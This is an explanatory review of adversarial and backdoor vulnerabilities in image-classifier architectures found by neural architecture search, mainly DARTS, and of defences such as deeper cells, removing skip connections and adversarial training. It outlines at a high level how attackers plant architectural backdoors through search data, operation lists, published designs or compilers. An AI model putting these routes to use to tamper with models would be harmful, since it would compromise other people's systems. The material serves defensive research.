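# Defences against architecture-level weaknesses in neural architecture search, and their limits

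## How architecture search works and how it can leave a model weak

Neural architecture search (NAS) is a way of designing neural networks in which an algorithm, rather than an engineer, chooses the layers and the connections between them. A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the object in it, through many layers of arithmetic. Training sets the numbers in those layers, which are called weights. The architecture is set before training starts and consists of the layers, what each one computes and where its result goes next. NAS automates the trial and error that people used for years to design architectures, a few of which, such as ResNet and DenseNet, became standard.

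Engineers first judged searched architectures by their accuracy, which was good, and only later asked whether they were easy to attack. A searched architecture can be fragile because the search aimed only for accuracy, or because someone steered the choice toward a weak design. In both cases the weakness lies in the architecture, so retraining a suspect model on clean data, the usual remedy, may not remove it. Some defences therefore change the search, and others inspect the architecture it produces.

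### Searching with DARTS

Early searches took a lot of computation because every candidate needed at least some training before it could be scored. *DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018) cites 2,000 GPU days (one graphics processor running for 2,000 days) for a search by reinforcement learning and 3,150 for a search by evolution. The paper's method, differentiable architecture search (DARTS), cut this to a few GPU days.

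DARTS searches for a cell, not a whole network. A cell is a small pattern of operations that the full network repeats, usually 20 times for CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. The pattern is a graph without loops, in which nodes hold intermediate results and connections carry them forward. For images the cell has seven nodes: two receive the outputs of the two preceding cells, four each add up what arrives over their incoming connections, and the last joins those four sums into the cell's output. DARTS searches for two kinds of cell, a normal one and a "reduction" cell that shrinks the image and appears a third and two thirds of the way through the network.

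The search can place one of eight operations on each connection. Four are kinds of convolution, which slides a small learned filter over the image. Two are pooling steps, which replace each small patch by its maximum or its average. The seventh is a skip connection, which passes its input on unchanged, and the eighth, called "zero", means no connection. With these eight operations, the DARTS search space contains about 10<sup>18</sup> architectures, according to Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) in *On the Privacy Risks of Cell-Based NAS Architectures*.

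Nobody can try that many, so DARTS postpones the choice. During the search every connection carries all eight operations at once, blended in adjustable proportions. Each connection has its own eight scores, $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_8$, one for each operation. A function called softmax turns them into positive shares $p_1$ to $p_8$ that add up to one, and the shares set the blend:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{\alpha_k}}{e^{\alpha_1}+\dots+e^{\alpha_8}},\qquad \text{output}=p_1\,o_1(x)+\dots+p_8\,o_8(x)$$

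Here $x$ is the connection's input and $o_k(x)$ is the output of operation $k$. If all eight scores are equal, each operation contributes an eighth of the result. Raising one score by 1 increases that operation's share to about 28%. Because the shares change smoothly with the scores, the algorithm can improve the architecture by gradient descent, which also trains the weights and works by making small changes that reduce the error.

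There are now two sets of numbers to fit, the weights $w$ and the scores $\alpha$, and DARTS fits them on different data. The weights have to do well on the training data. The scores have to do well on validation data, which play no part in fitting the weights:

$$\min_{\alpha}\;L_{val}(w^*(\alpha),\alpha)\quad\text{where}\quad w^*(\alpha)=\arg\min_{w}L_{train}(w,\alpha)$$

$L$ is the loss, a measure of error. For any given scores, the inner part of the formula finds the weights with the lowest training loss. The outer part searches for the scores whose weights give the lowest validation loss.

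Solving the inner problem exactly would take a full training run for every small change in the scores. DARTS instead takes a single training step, $w-\xi\nabla_w L_{train}(w,\alpha)$ with a small step size $\xi$, and treats the result as if it were the fully trained network. It alternates between one step for the scores and one for the weights until both settle, so the search never measures how a candidate performs after full training. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) describes the same alternation.

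When the search stops, DARTS turns the blend into an ordinary network. On each connection it keeps the operation with the largest share, excluding "zero", and each middle node keeps only its two strongest incoming connections, so 8 of the 14 possible connections remain. Liu and colleagues ran the search four times and picked the cell that performed best after a short round of training. They then discarded the weights from the search and trained the chosen architecture from random values. The resulting network had 3.3 million weights and misclassified 2.76% of the CIFAR-10 test images.

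### Weak by accident and weak by design

The two-level objective rewards only accuracy on clean data, so the search can produce a fragile architecture without anyone intending it. Attackers can exploit this accidental fragility without access to the search. Often an attacker controls only the inputs to the finished model, and changes a photograph too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make the model answer wrongly. Other attackers tamper with the model's training examples, or send it queries in order to copy it.

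An architectural backdoor is there because someone put it there, and that person can set it off with a chosen input, the trigger. How an attacker tampers with an architecture depends on what they control:

- **The search data.** An attacker can try to steer the choice of architecture by poisoning the images that the search uses. *Hard Work Does Not Always Pay Off* (2024) describes such an attack, with images whose labels remain correct, and reports that DARTS withstood it. The aim there was a worse architecture, without any trigger.
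- **The list of operations.** An attacker can slip a flawed building block into the search space and leave it to the search to select it.
- **The published architecture.** Here the attacker needs no access to anyone else's search. It is enough that other people download the design and train it on their own data. The design may consist entirely of ordinary operations, as in EVAS, an attack that searches for exploitable cells, or it may contain an added path, such as one that reacts to a checkerboard pattern.

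Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025) describe the compiler as another point of entry in their Alan Turing Institute survey, *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*. The compiler converts a finished model into the form in which it runs, so a tampered compiler can insert a path after training.

Retraining from scratch removes a backdoor stored in a model's weights but not one built into its architecture, which the new training run reuses. Skip connections and pooling steps have no weights to discard, and a path from input to output stays in place regardless of the values the training settles on. Childress and colleagues explain that architectural backdoors persist because the routing is part of the graph, so the backdoor works again once the new weights have converged. In NAS, retraining is not an extra precaution, since DARTS already discards the search weights.

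Accidental fragility depends less strictly on the architecture. A fragile design makes some sets of weights easier to reach than others, but a different kind of training can counteract this tendency. Only experiments can show how strong it is.

### Ten search methods against seven hand-designed networks

The founding experiment comes from *On the Security Risks of AutoML* by Pang, Xi and colleagues (2021), presented at USENIX Security in 2022. They compared architectures from ten NAS methods, including DARTS, with seven hand-designed networks, including ResNet, DenseNet and VGG. One of the ten methods drew an architecture at random from the search space. They trained all 17 networks the same way, for 600 passes over the data, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar pictures in 100 classes) and ImageNet32, a cut-down, 60-class version of ImageNet.

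The searched networks matched or exceeded the hand-designed ones on clean accuracy, the share of untampered test images that a model classifies correctly. On CIFAR-10 they scored between 96.7% and 97.2%, against 95.1% to 96.8% for the hand-designed networks. On ImageNet32 they scored between 72.2% and 76.8%, against 62.3% to 73.9%. A user who looked only at these figures would have good reason to prefer the searched networks.

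The main attack was evasion, which alters an input at the time of use. Pang and colleagues used a version called projected gradient descent (PGD), which computes the small change to each pixel that would push the model towards the attacker's chosen class, takes a step in that direction and repeats. The total change to any pixel had to stay within 8/255 of the brightness range, about 3%. They measured the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended output, on 1,000 test images. In the easy case, the attacker had three steps to reach the class that the model already ranked second. In the hard case, the attacker had seven steps to reach the class that the model ranked last. On CIFAR-10, attacks on the searched networks succeeded more than 90% of the time in the easy case and more than 75% in the hard one. The hand-designed networks resisted attacks better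 on all three datasets, though the difference shrank as the permitted change grew, because almost every attack then succeeds.

The searched networks also tended to fail on the same images. In a version of the hard test that allowed half as much change to each image, more than 300 of the 1,000 images fooled seven searched networks, while fewer than ten fooled seven hand-designed ones. The gap remained when the attacker could not see inside the model and had to estimate the gradient from queries.

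Four more attacks followed.

To test poisoning, the experimenters gave random wrong labels to up to 40% of the training images. With 20% of the CIFAR-100 labels corrupted, the searched networks lost about 4 percentage points more accuracy than the hand-designed ones, and the gap widened with more corruption.

In *backdoor injection*, the attacker plants a backdoor in the weights by retraining a clean model to respond to a small patch. On CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate was close to 100% on most searched networks, and it lowered their clean accuracy by less than 3 points. This finding is about how readily a weight backdoor can be trained into an architecture with no backdoor of its own, so it is not evidence about architectural backdoors.

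In model stealing, the attacker queries a victim model and trains a copy on its answers. The measure was cross-entropy, which is lower when the copy's predictions are closer to the victim's. With a DenseNet as the copy and 8,000 queries, cross-entropy was 1.51 for a ResNet victim and 1.25 for a DenseNet victim, compared with 1.12 for DARTS and 1.05 for ENAS, another search method. With a ResNet as the copy, the figures for all four victims were nearly the same, between 1.26 and 1.29.

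In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to tell whether a given picture was in the training set, using only the labels that the model returns. The attack's score runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for certainty. On CIFAR-100, it averaged more than 0.05 higher against the searched networks than against the hand-designed ones, where it was close to 0.5. On ImageNet32 the order reversed, and the hand-designed networks seemed to leak more.

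The pattern is broad, but it is clearest for evasion and backdoor injection and weakest for membership inference, where it depends on the dataset.

### The explanation by fast early learning

Pang and colleagues trace all five results to the way NAS evaluates candidate architectures. Each step in their argument depends on the one before it, and the evidence is much stronger for some steps than for others.

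DARTS scores an architecture after one approximate training step, and other methods score theirs after a few passes over the data. At that point, a design that learns quickly at the start will score better than one that learns slowly but ends up just as good, so the search should favour fast learners.

Shu, Wang and Cai (2019), in *Understanding Architectures Learnt by Cell-based Neural Architecture Search*, had already tested whether searched cells learn fast. They randomly rewired the connections in cells found by popular search methods, then trained the originals and the variants for comparison. The original DARTS cell converged fastest and most steadily on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. At a high learning rate, one of its variants failed to train. The search plausibly selected these cells because they converge quickly, but the experiment tested only the finished cells, so this is an inference.

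Why do they learn fast? Shu and colleagues point to a known bound on gradient descent, due to Ghadimi and Lan. With a fixed step size $\gamma$, the expected squared length of the gradient after $N$ steps is at most

$$\frac{2\,(f(w_0)-f^*)}{N\gamma}+L\sigma^2\gamma$$

where $f(w_0)-f^*$ is the distance of the starting loss from the lowest possible loss. Two quantities in the second term depend on the architecture. $L$ limits how abruptly the gradient changes from one point to the next, so a small $L$ means a smooth loss. $\sigma^2$ is the gradient variance, the amount by which the gradient differs from one training example to another. If both are small, training is quick and stable.

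Both groups found these properties in trained networks. The DARTS cell had a smoother loss and lower gradient variance than its rewired variants. Pang and colleagues found that, before training, searched networks had a gradient variance more than a hundred times smaller than hand-designed ones. It then rose during training, while that of hand-designed networks barely changed. This weakens the argument somewhat, since an attacker targets the trained network.

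Fast learning is linked to the depth and width of the cell. Depth is the number of connections on the longest path through the cell, and width reflects how many middle nodes connect directly to the cell's inputs. Shu and colleagues found that popular methods return cells close to the widest and shallowest that the search space allows. The nine searched cells that Pang and colleagues list have an average depth of about 2.8, where the minimum is 2. AmoebaNet, DrNAS and PDARTS are exceptions, with a depth of 4.

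Skip connections fit the chain less well. Pang and colleagues write that NAS overuses them, but of the nine cells they list, five have more than one and four have exactly one. When Shu and colleagues kept a cell's wiring and swapped its operations at random, the speed of learning hardly changed, so fast learning by itself would not explain a surplus of skip connections. The case against them rests on separate findings, cited by Pang and colleagues, that the scores in DARTS-like searches tend to drift towards skip connections and that skip connections give an attacker more accurate gradients.

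The last link, from smooth loss and low variance to successful attacks, is conjecture. PGD relies on the gradient, which remains a good guide from step to step when the loss is smooth. A network that fits its data easily should also fit poisoned labels and backdoor patches easily. A simple loss surface should be easier to copy, and a smooth boundary between classes should make it easier to measure a picture's distance from that boundary, as label-only membership inference does. Pang and colleagues did not vary smoothness on its own to see whether vulnerability followed. The closest they came was building modified DARTS cells, which differ in other respects too. They also offer a theorem to extend smoothness from the weights to the inputs, where evasion takes place. But the theorem concerns how fast the gradient changes, while its proof bounds the gradient's size, so this step depends on their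 plots of the loss around randomly chosen pictures.

In *AdvRush*, Mok, Na and colleagues (2021) start from the opposite premise. They argue that an attacker can raise the loss more with a small change to an input when the loss curves more sharply around it, so they designed a search that rewards smoothness in order to obtain robust networks. The two positions are not quite contradictory, because a smooth slope is even but can be steep or gentle. An even slope gives the attacker a reliable gradient, but each step gains a lot only if the slope is also steep. If that is right, smoothness alone cannot cause the fragility, and the explanation is missing a reason why searched networks should also have steep slopes.

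### Does the gap hold up?

It does for strong evasion attacks on CIFAR-10. *On Adversarial Robustness* (Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) reports a separate comparison from about the same time, in which no network had adversarial training (training on altered inputs). It gives accuracy under attack, so a higher number here means a sturdier network. The one-step attack in the table, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), is related to PGD but weaker; PGD took ten steps. The ImageNet figures are more lenient than the rest because they count an answer as correct if it is among the model's top five.

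| Network | CIFAR-10, one step | CIFAR-10, PGD | Flowers-102, PGD | ImageNet, PGD (top five) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 52.4% | 24.3% | 11.2% | 2.4% |
| DenseNet-169 | 53.5% | 26.2% | 18.6% | 10.5% |
| VGG-16 | 52.4% | 20.0% | 27.6% | 1.6% |
| DARTS | 58.5% | 7.1% | 19.3% | 2.9% |
| PC-DARTS | 60.6% | 9.8% | 6.8% | 4.8% |

Under PGD on CIFAR-10 the difference is large, and every searched network in the study scored below every hand-designed one. Results on the other two datasets are mixed. DARTS beats both ResNet-18 and DenseNet-169 on Flowers-102, a set of flower photographs in 102 classes. On ImageNet, the hand-designed networks' lead is due to DenseNet, and EfficientNet, a family that scales up a searched base network, did better than any hand-designed network. Its best member scored 17.0%.

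DARTS withstands a single-step attack better than ResNet-18 does, and collapses only when the attacker can recompute the gradient along the way. These results are hard to reconcile with the smoothness explanation. If the gradient of a searched network were an especially good guide for the attacker, a single large step along it should do especially great damage. The results are what one would expect if the loss curved more around the input.

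Devaguptapu and colleagues also tested whether the weakness comes from the search or the search space. They drew cells at random from the DARTS space and trained them in the usual way. These cells averaged 14.5% accuracy under PGD over four runs, with a wide spread, against 7.1% for the searched cell. The researchers conclude that the search space is not the source of the weakness, but the random cells recover less than half of the distance to ResNet-18, so the search accounts for only part of the gap. Size may explain some of the rest. The random cells made networks of about 2.7 million weights, several times smaller than a typical ResNet-18, and in four of the five network families that the study examined on ImageNet, the larger members were generally more robust. However, networks of the same size can also differ in robustness. *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (2023), a dataset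 of attacks on all 6,466 distinct architectures in a small search space called NAS-Bench-201, includes networks with the same number of weights whose average accuracy under attack ranges from 21% to 40%.

Huang and colleagues repeated the membership inference comparison with ten searched and ten hand-designed networks, four datasets and five levels of attacker knowledge, and found the reverse of the earlier result. In one setting on CIFAR-10, where the attacker sees the model's confidence scores and trains a stand-in model on similar data, nine of the ten searched networks leaked less than every hand-designed one. They attribute the disagreement to sampling, because the code that Pang and colleagues released picked test pictures on which the model was very confident, and these do not represent the whole dataset.

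That criticism is strong, but the new comparison is also flawed. Huang and colleagues trained on a quarter of each dataset, and their accuracy figures imply that the hand-designed networks fit their CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly, while DARTS reached only about 80% accuracy on its training images and ENAS about 66%. A network that has not memorised its training data has less to leak. Some of the searched networks did fit their data fully, and one of them, TENAS, was among the leakiest. It seems safest to treat the question of which kind of network leaks more as unsettled. For poisoning, backdoor injection and model stealing, the evidence still comes mainly from the original study.

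In *Robust NAS under adversarial training*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained the same 6,466 architectures of NAS-Bench-201 on attacked images, using about 107,000 GPU hours. Like the 2023 dataset, their benchmark ranks the members of one search space against each other, so it cannot show whether hand-designed networks are sturdier. It does show that architecture still matters after adversarial training, since accuracy under the one-step attack on CIFAR-10 ranged from roughly 40% to 70%. Wu and colleagues also ranked the architectures by their accuracy under PGD, once after ordinary training and once after adversarial training. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.38, where 1 would mean the same order, so tests like those of Pang and colleagues may be a poor guide for someone choosing an architecture to train against attacks.

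## Deeper cells and fewer skip connections

If architecture search returns fragile cells because it favours designs that learn fast, an engineer can push it towards designs that learn more slowly. Pang and colleagues tried this on DARTS by making the cell deeper and removing its skip connections. Most of their attacks then succeeded less often, but wrong labels in the training data did more damage.

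### Making the cell deeper

A cell's depth is the number of connections in its longest path. If all four middle nodes of a DARTS cell read only from the cell's inputs, every path has two connections, one into a middle node and one out of it. If each middle node reads from the one before, the longest path runs through all four and has five connections, the maximum for this kind of cell.

An engineer can rewire a cell after the search returns it. This adds no search time, and DARTS trains the chosen cell from randomly initialised weights anyway.

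The alternative is to change how the search evaluates candidate architectures. DARTS takes one training step before it evaluates a set of scores. Pang and colleagues propose taking five, to give architectures that learn more slowly a little longer to catch up. They mention the added search time but give no figure. The search should take at most about five times as long, since it would take five times as many of these training steps and the rest of its work would stay about the same.

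Five steps are still very few. A full training run in the same study took more than 300,000 steps, based on 600 passes over CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images in batches of 96. This comparison exaggerates the gap because DARTS carries its weights over from one round to the next, but it is far from clear that four more steps would change which cell the search selects.

### Discouraging skip connections

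Here too, an engineer can edit the finished cell by replacing each skip connection with a convolution. The other option is to make the search less likely to choose skip connections. Pang and colleagues suggest multiplying the skip connection's score by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 before softmax turns the scores into shares.

Suppose that a connection has only two candidates, a skip connection with a score of 1.0 and a convolution with a score of 0.8. The skip connection's share is

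$$\frac{e^{1.0}}{e^{1.0}+e^{0.8}}\approx 0.55$$

and DARTS would keep it. A factor of 0.5 cuts its score to 0.5, and the share becomes

$$\frac{e^{0.5}}{e^{0.5}+e^{0.8}}\approx 0.43$$

so the convolution wins.

The same factor has the opposite effect when the score is negative. With scores of −1.0 for the skip connection and −1.2 for the convolution, the skip connection again starts with a share of 0.55, because softmax depends only on the difference between scores. Halving −1.0 raises it to −0.5, and the share rises to 0.67. In ordinary DARTS, adding the same number to every score changes nothing, but once the factor is applied, the overall level of the scores determines whether it suppresses or promotes skip connections.

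Pang and colleagues do not discuss this problem, but a simple solution is to multiply $e^{\alpha}$ by the factor instead of $\alpha$ itself, which always lowers the share. With a factor of 0.5, this is the same as subtracting 0.69 from the score, and it lowers the share to 0.38 in both examples. The search could still partly reverse this reduction, because gradient descent can raise the skip connection's score again.

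### Results on CIFAR-10

Pang and colleagues seem to have made the cells they tested by editing, not by changing the search. The *Artifact Appendix* that accompanies their code describes a script that generates all of these cells from the finished DARTS cell. The results therefore show how edited cells behave, but they are not evidence that five training steps lead to deeper cells or that the factor leads to fewer skip connections.

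The variant DARTS-i has a deeper cell, DARTS-ii has 3×3 convolutions in place of the skip connections, and DARTS-iii has both changes. The attacks and their settings were the same as in the comparison with hand-designed networks.

| Network | Evasion success, easy target | Evasion success, hard target | Backdoor success | Clean accuracy lost to the backdoor | Membership inference score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
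| DARTS | 100.0% | 86.7% | 99.9% | 2.7 points | 0.562 |
| DARTS-i (deeper) | 88.3% | 72.7% | 90.4% | 4.6 points | 0.534 |
| DARTS-ii (no skips) | 93.0% | 75.0% | 98.8% | 3.0 points | 0.531 |
| DARTS-iii (both) | 82.0% | 65.6% | 84.2% | 4.6 points | 0.527 |

DARTS-i has a depth of 5, but the paper gives the original cell's depth as 3 in one place and 2 in another, and the accepted manuscript still has both figures. The correct figure is almost certainly 3. A depth of 2 would mean that no middle node takes input from another, but one does in the cell that Liu and colleagues published.

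Deepening the cell helped more than removing skip connections against evasion, and much more against backdoor injection. Removing skip connections barely affected the backdoor in the original cell, but took off another 6 points in the deeper one. Perhaps the signal in a shallow cell has a short route to the output even without skip connections, so removing them matters only when the cell is deep.

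The membership inference figures are the least reliable. Pang and colleagues tested 2,000 pictures, half of them from the training set, which gives the score a standard error of about 0.013. The differences among the three variants are smaller than that, and the fall from 0.562 to 0.527 is borderline statistically significant.

Depth made the larger difference in model stealing too. The *Artifact Appendix* reports a cross-entropy about 0.5 higher for the attacker's copy of the two deep variants, which means a worse copy. Removing skip connections increased the cross-entropy only a little.

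The *Artifact Appendix* also lists the typical gaps between searched and hand-designed networks on CIFAR-10, which are about 10 points for evasion, 2 points for backdoor injection, 0.04 for membership inference and 0.3 for model stealing. DARTS-iii's gains match or exceed all four gaps. The two edits therefore seem to remove about as much weakness as the search had added, which is the best argument for them. But hand-designed networks are also easy to attack, and the edits barely hinder an attacker who still succeeds on 82% of pictures.

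### Why poisoning got worse

The fast-learning account predicts that a deeper cell should suffer less from poisoned data, because a cell that is harder to fit should learn fewer of the wrong labels. But in the experiment, the deep variants lost about 7 points (±3) more accuracy when 40% of the training labels were wrong. Removing skip connections also increased the damage from poisoning, though by less.

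Pang and colleagues suggest that the deeper cell is also harder to fit to the clean data. The network has to pick out the correct labels from among the wrong ones, and it picks out fewer if it learns slowly from clean examples. The same difficulty may explain the losses in the backdoor test, where the attacker's retraining lowered the deep variants' clean accuracy by 4.6 points instead of 2.7. This is partly a drawback for the attacker, because an owner is more likely to notice a larger loss.

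The length of training may have influenced the result. The paper lists 50 passes over the data for networks in the poisoning test, against 600 for ordinary training. Networks that learn slowly do worst in a short run, so some of the extra damage might disappear with more passes. But more passes would also give the networks more time to memorise the wrong labels, so the effect of longer training is hard to predict.

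So far, the deeper cell trades one weakness for another. It makes the model harder to fit and its gradient harder to follow, which hinders attackers but also makes training harder for the owner. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on who supplies the training data. A firm that checks its own labels but accepts pictures from anyone might well gain from a deeper cell. A firm that trains on labels collected from the web might lose even if nobody attacks it, because the wrong labels in this test were random and ordinary mistakes could do similar harm.

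### Weak points in the evidence

The most important missing number is the clean accuracy of the three variants. Pang and colleagues write that their changes reduce model performance by a non-trivial amount, but they don't give the size of the drop in either the paper or the *Artifact Appendix*. In the appendix, they only warn engineers to make sure that the edits do not cause a significant drop. Without the figure, nobody can tell whether the gain in robustness is worth the lost accuracy. It would also help interpret the membership inference scores, since a network that fits its training data less closely has less information about that data to leak.

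The evasion attacks were short, with three steps for the easy target and seven for the hard one. Three steps of 2/255 each can move a pixel by at most 6/255 from where the attack starts, which is less than the rules allowed. If a deeper cell works by making the gradient less useful to the attacker, an attacker who knows this will take more steps, and the table does not show how the variants would hold up against a longer attack. In tests by Devaguptapu and colleagues, the original DARTS network held up well against one step but collapsed under ten.

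Each variant is also a single cell tested on a single dataset, and all three come from one search method. The *Artifact Appendix* recommends running the scripts three to five times to reduce randomness, but the table gives one number per test and no measure of spread. The edits also change more than they are meant to. Replacing a skip connection with a convolution adds weights, so DARTS-ii is a larger network than DARTS, and larger networks are often more robust. With a fixed number of connections, a deeper cell is also narrower, because fewer middle nodes can connect directly to the inputs.

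Another result in the study suggests that a deep cell with few skip connections is not necessarily robust. DrNAS returned a cell of depth 4 with a single skip connection, and after adversarial training it was less accurate and less robust than DARTS.

All of this concerns accidental fragility. The table does include a backdoor, but it is in the weights. Neither edit was designed to find or remove a backdoor in the architecture, and handicapping skip connections does not fix a flawed convolution in the list of operations.

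### Later findings on depth and width

Later studies agree that depth and width matter, but few support a general rule that deeper networks are more robust. The broadest, *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022), covered 343 depth settings and 512 width settings for residual networks, which are built from blocks with skip connections. It found no substantial correlation between robustness and either depth or width. However, networks that required the same amount of computation differed a lot in robustness, depending on how their blocks were spread over three stages, each of which processes the image at a different resolution.

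The last stage seems to be the best one to shrink. In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021), making the last stage shallower or narrower could improve robustness against a 20-step PGD attack, while doing the same to either of the earlier stages reduced it. *Robust Principles* (2023) accordingly leaves the last stage out of its design rule for the ratio of width to depth. This ratio is a natural thing to study because, with a fixed number of weights, a deeper network has to be narrower.

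These three studies used adversarial training and varied the number of blocks in a network rather than the length of the path inside a cell, so they are only indirect evidence about DARTS-i. For ordinary residual networks, *Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness* (2022) reports that ResNet-152, which has over eight times as many layers as ResNet-18, is marginally more susceptible to attack. If depth by itself gave much protection, ResNet-152 should be much less susceptible.

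Depth can also help attackers who can tamper with a model's weights. *Adversarial Parameter Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes small changes to the weights that barely reduce a model's accuracy on clean inputs but make it easier to fool. In one example, clean accuracy fell only from 80% to 77%, while accuracy under attack fell from 45% to 30%. Adding layers made the attack easier, while width made much less difference.

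The best evidence for deeper cells comes from privacy research. Huang and colleagues measured membership inference on 2,678 accurate architectures from the DARTS search space and compared the cells that leaked most and least. In the normal cells that leaked least, more of the convolutions ran between middle nodes rather than directly from the cell's inputs, which tends to make the path longer. The researchers then edited the cells of ten randomly chosen architectures to follow this safer pattern. Fixing up to three connections in each normal cell and each reduction cell lowered the average attack score from 0.814 to 0.780, and in this test clean accuracy rose from 78.7% to 80.6%. They also found that networks with more cells leaked less, but cells with more middle nodes leaked more.

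The same study casts doubt on replacing skip connections with convolutions. Convolutions were more common in the leaky architectures, especially in the reduction cells. Average pooling in those cells was 175% more frequent among the architectures that leaked least. Huang and colleagues therefore advise using convolutions in moderation and attaching few of them directly to the inputs. Yet they also cite earlier work in which convolutions on direct connections made searched networks more robust to evasion attacks, so the same change may protect against evasion while exposing a model's training data.

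### Later findings on skip connections

Koh, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Skip Connections to Model Inversion Attacks*, give the clearest account of how a skip connection can help an attacker. In model inversion, the attacker uses a trained model to reconstruct pictures from its training set, such as the faces of people it recognises. The attacker starts with a generated picture and follows the gradient back through the network to make it more like the target. A block with a skip connection turns its input $z$ into $z+g(z)$, where $g$ stands for the block's convolutions. The gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to the block's input is then

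$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{next}}\left(1+\frac{\partial g}{\partial z}\right)$$

where $z_{next}$ is the block's output. The 1 comes from the skip connection and lets the gradient through even if the convolutions pass on almost nothing. Take four blocks in a row and treat $\partial g/\partial z$ as a plain number, 0.1. With skip connections the gradient is multiplied by $1.1^4$, or about 1.5. Without them it is multiplied by $0.1^4$ and nearly vanishes.

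Koh and colleagues removed the skip connections from one stage at a time, retrained each network and attacked it again. They counted an attack as successful if a separate model recognised the right person in the reconstructed picture. Removing the last stage's skip connections lowered the success rate from 82.8% to 68.4% for ResNet-50 and from 88.1% to 24.5% for DenseNet-121, which relies on skip connections much more heavily. They propose removing only those in the last stage, which in many cases keeps the loss of accuracy small and is more selective than replacing every skip connection in every cell. The connections have to be removed before training. RepVGG, which folds them into the neighbouring convolutions afterwards, gave no protection because the gradients stay the same.

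For evasion, however, some evidence suggests that skip connections are not fragile in themselves. *Architectural Adversarial Robustness* (2020) compares networks with and without skip connections that have the same number of weights, which avoids the difference in size between DARTS and DARTS-ii. Among narrow networks, those with skip connections were generally more robust. The exceptions were two depths at which the networks with skip connections reached zero training loss extremely quickly and then stopped improving. These exceptions fit the idea that fast learning leads to fragility.

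Backdoor researchers agree that triggers pass easily through skip connections, but not on how to respond. *BadRes* (2022) presents an attack that exploits skip connections and succeeds 97% of the time on average. *Backdoor Defense via Suppressing Model Shortcuts* (2022) presents a defence that weakens the skip connections in a suspicious model's critical layers and then trains the model a little further. The researchers found that weakening these connections significantly reduced the attack's success, a larger effect than Pang and colleagues achieved by removing skip connections from the shallow DARTS cell.

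*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) takes the opposite approach and adds a shortcut. The extra branch absorbs the poisoned examples early in training, before the rest of the network can learn them. On CIFAR-100, this cut the success rate of a standard backdoor attack on a ResNet-18 from 100% to zero. The researchers also tried an attack designed to bypass the defence by keeping the poisoned examples out of the shortcut, and it succeeded only 0.01% of the time. Pang and colleagues did not test their variants this way.

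## Searching for robustness and training against attacks

Deeper cells and fewer skip connections are changes to a network's shape meant to make attacks fail more often. A more direct approach is to use attacks while building the network, either by training the finished architecture on attacked images (adversarial training) or by running a search that scores candidates on robustness as well as accuracy. Most studies of robust search do both, so the final result depends on both the search and the training.

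### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low loss on the worst versions of those images that an attacker could make. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *When NAS Meets Robustness*, write this goal as

$$\min_{w}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x'\in S}L(y,M(x';w))\right]$$

where $x$ is a training image, $y$ its label and $M(x';w)$ the model's output. $S$ is the set of permitted alterations of $x$, usually those that change no pixel by more than 8/255. The inner part of the formula finds the most damaging image in that set, and the outer part finds weights that keep the average damage low.

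Nobody can solve the inner part exactly, so training approximates it with PGD. For each batch of images, it typically takes seven PGD steps to build attacked copies, then updates the weights once on those copies. Each PGD step and the weight update require a forward and backward pass through the network, so each batch takes eight such passes, compared with one in ordinary training. Training with a one-step attack would take only two, but Wu and colleagues warn that a network trained that way remains vulnerable to stronger attacks.

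An eightfold increase in training compute is practical for one network but not for thousands of candidates. Wu and colleagues took about 1.8 GPU hours to train each small network in their benchmark, with only 50 passes over the data. At that rate, training 1,000 candidates would take about 77 GPU days.

DARTS avoids training candidates separately, and the min-max objective can replace the ordinary loss in both halves of its two-level problem:

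$$\min_{\alpha}\;L^{adv}_{val}(w^*(\alpha),\alpha)\quad\text{where}\quad w^*(\alpha)=\arg\min_{w}L^{adv}_{train}(w,\alpha)$$

$L^{adv}$ is the loss on attacked images. Attacking the training images changes the weights that the candidates share, while attacking the validation images changes which operations get high scores. If the search uses both, every weight step and every score step needs its own seven-step attack, so the search takes roughly eight times as long.

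### Training a searched network against attacks

Pang and colleagues applied adversarial training after the search, on CIFAR-10, with seven attack steps and a perturbation limit of 8/255. They measured how much clean accuracy each network lost and how often an untargeted PGD attack still succeeded. DARTS and a few other searched networks did about as well as the hand-designed ones, while others, including DrNAS, did worse on both measures. The paper plots these results but doesn't give exact numbers. Pang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training may not be a universal solution for searched networks.

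In a similar test, Mok and colleagues adversarially trained seven architectures in the same way and attacked them with 20-step PGD and with AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks, one of which uses no gradients. The table below shows six of the seven. Its last row comes from *Zero-Cost Proxy for Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (Feng, Ou and colleagues, 2025), which used much the same training procedure. The attack columns give accuracy, so higher is better.

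| Network | Origin | Weights | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Hand-designed | 11.2M | 84.1% | 45.9% | 43.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | Hand-designed | 7.0M | 86.0% | 50.5% | 47.5% |
| DARTS | Search for accuracy | 3.3M | 85.2% | 50.5% | 46.8% |
| PDARTS | Search for accuracy | 3.4M | 85.4% | 51.3% | 48.5% |
| RobNet-free | Search for robustness | 5.6M | 85.0% | 52.1% | 48.6% |
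| AdvRush | Search for robustness | 4.2M | 87.3% | 53.1% | 50.1% |
| Network chosen by Feng and colleagues | Search for robustness | 3.4M | 85.6% | 52.8% | 50.0% |

After ordinary training, DARTS was much easier to attack than ResNet-18. After adversarial training, it was more robust than ResNet-18 and close to DenseNet-121, so adversarial training removed the weakness that came with the search, at least for DARTS.

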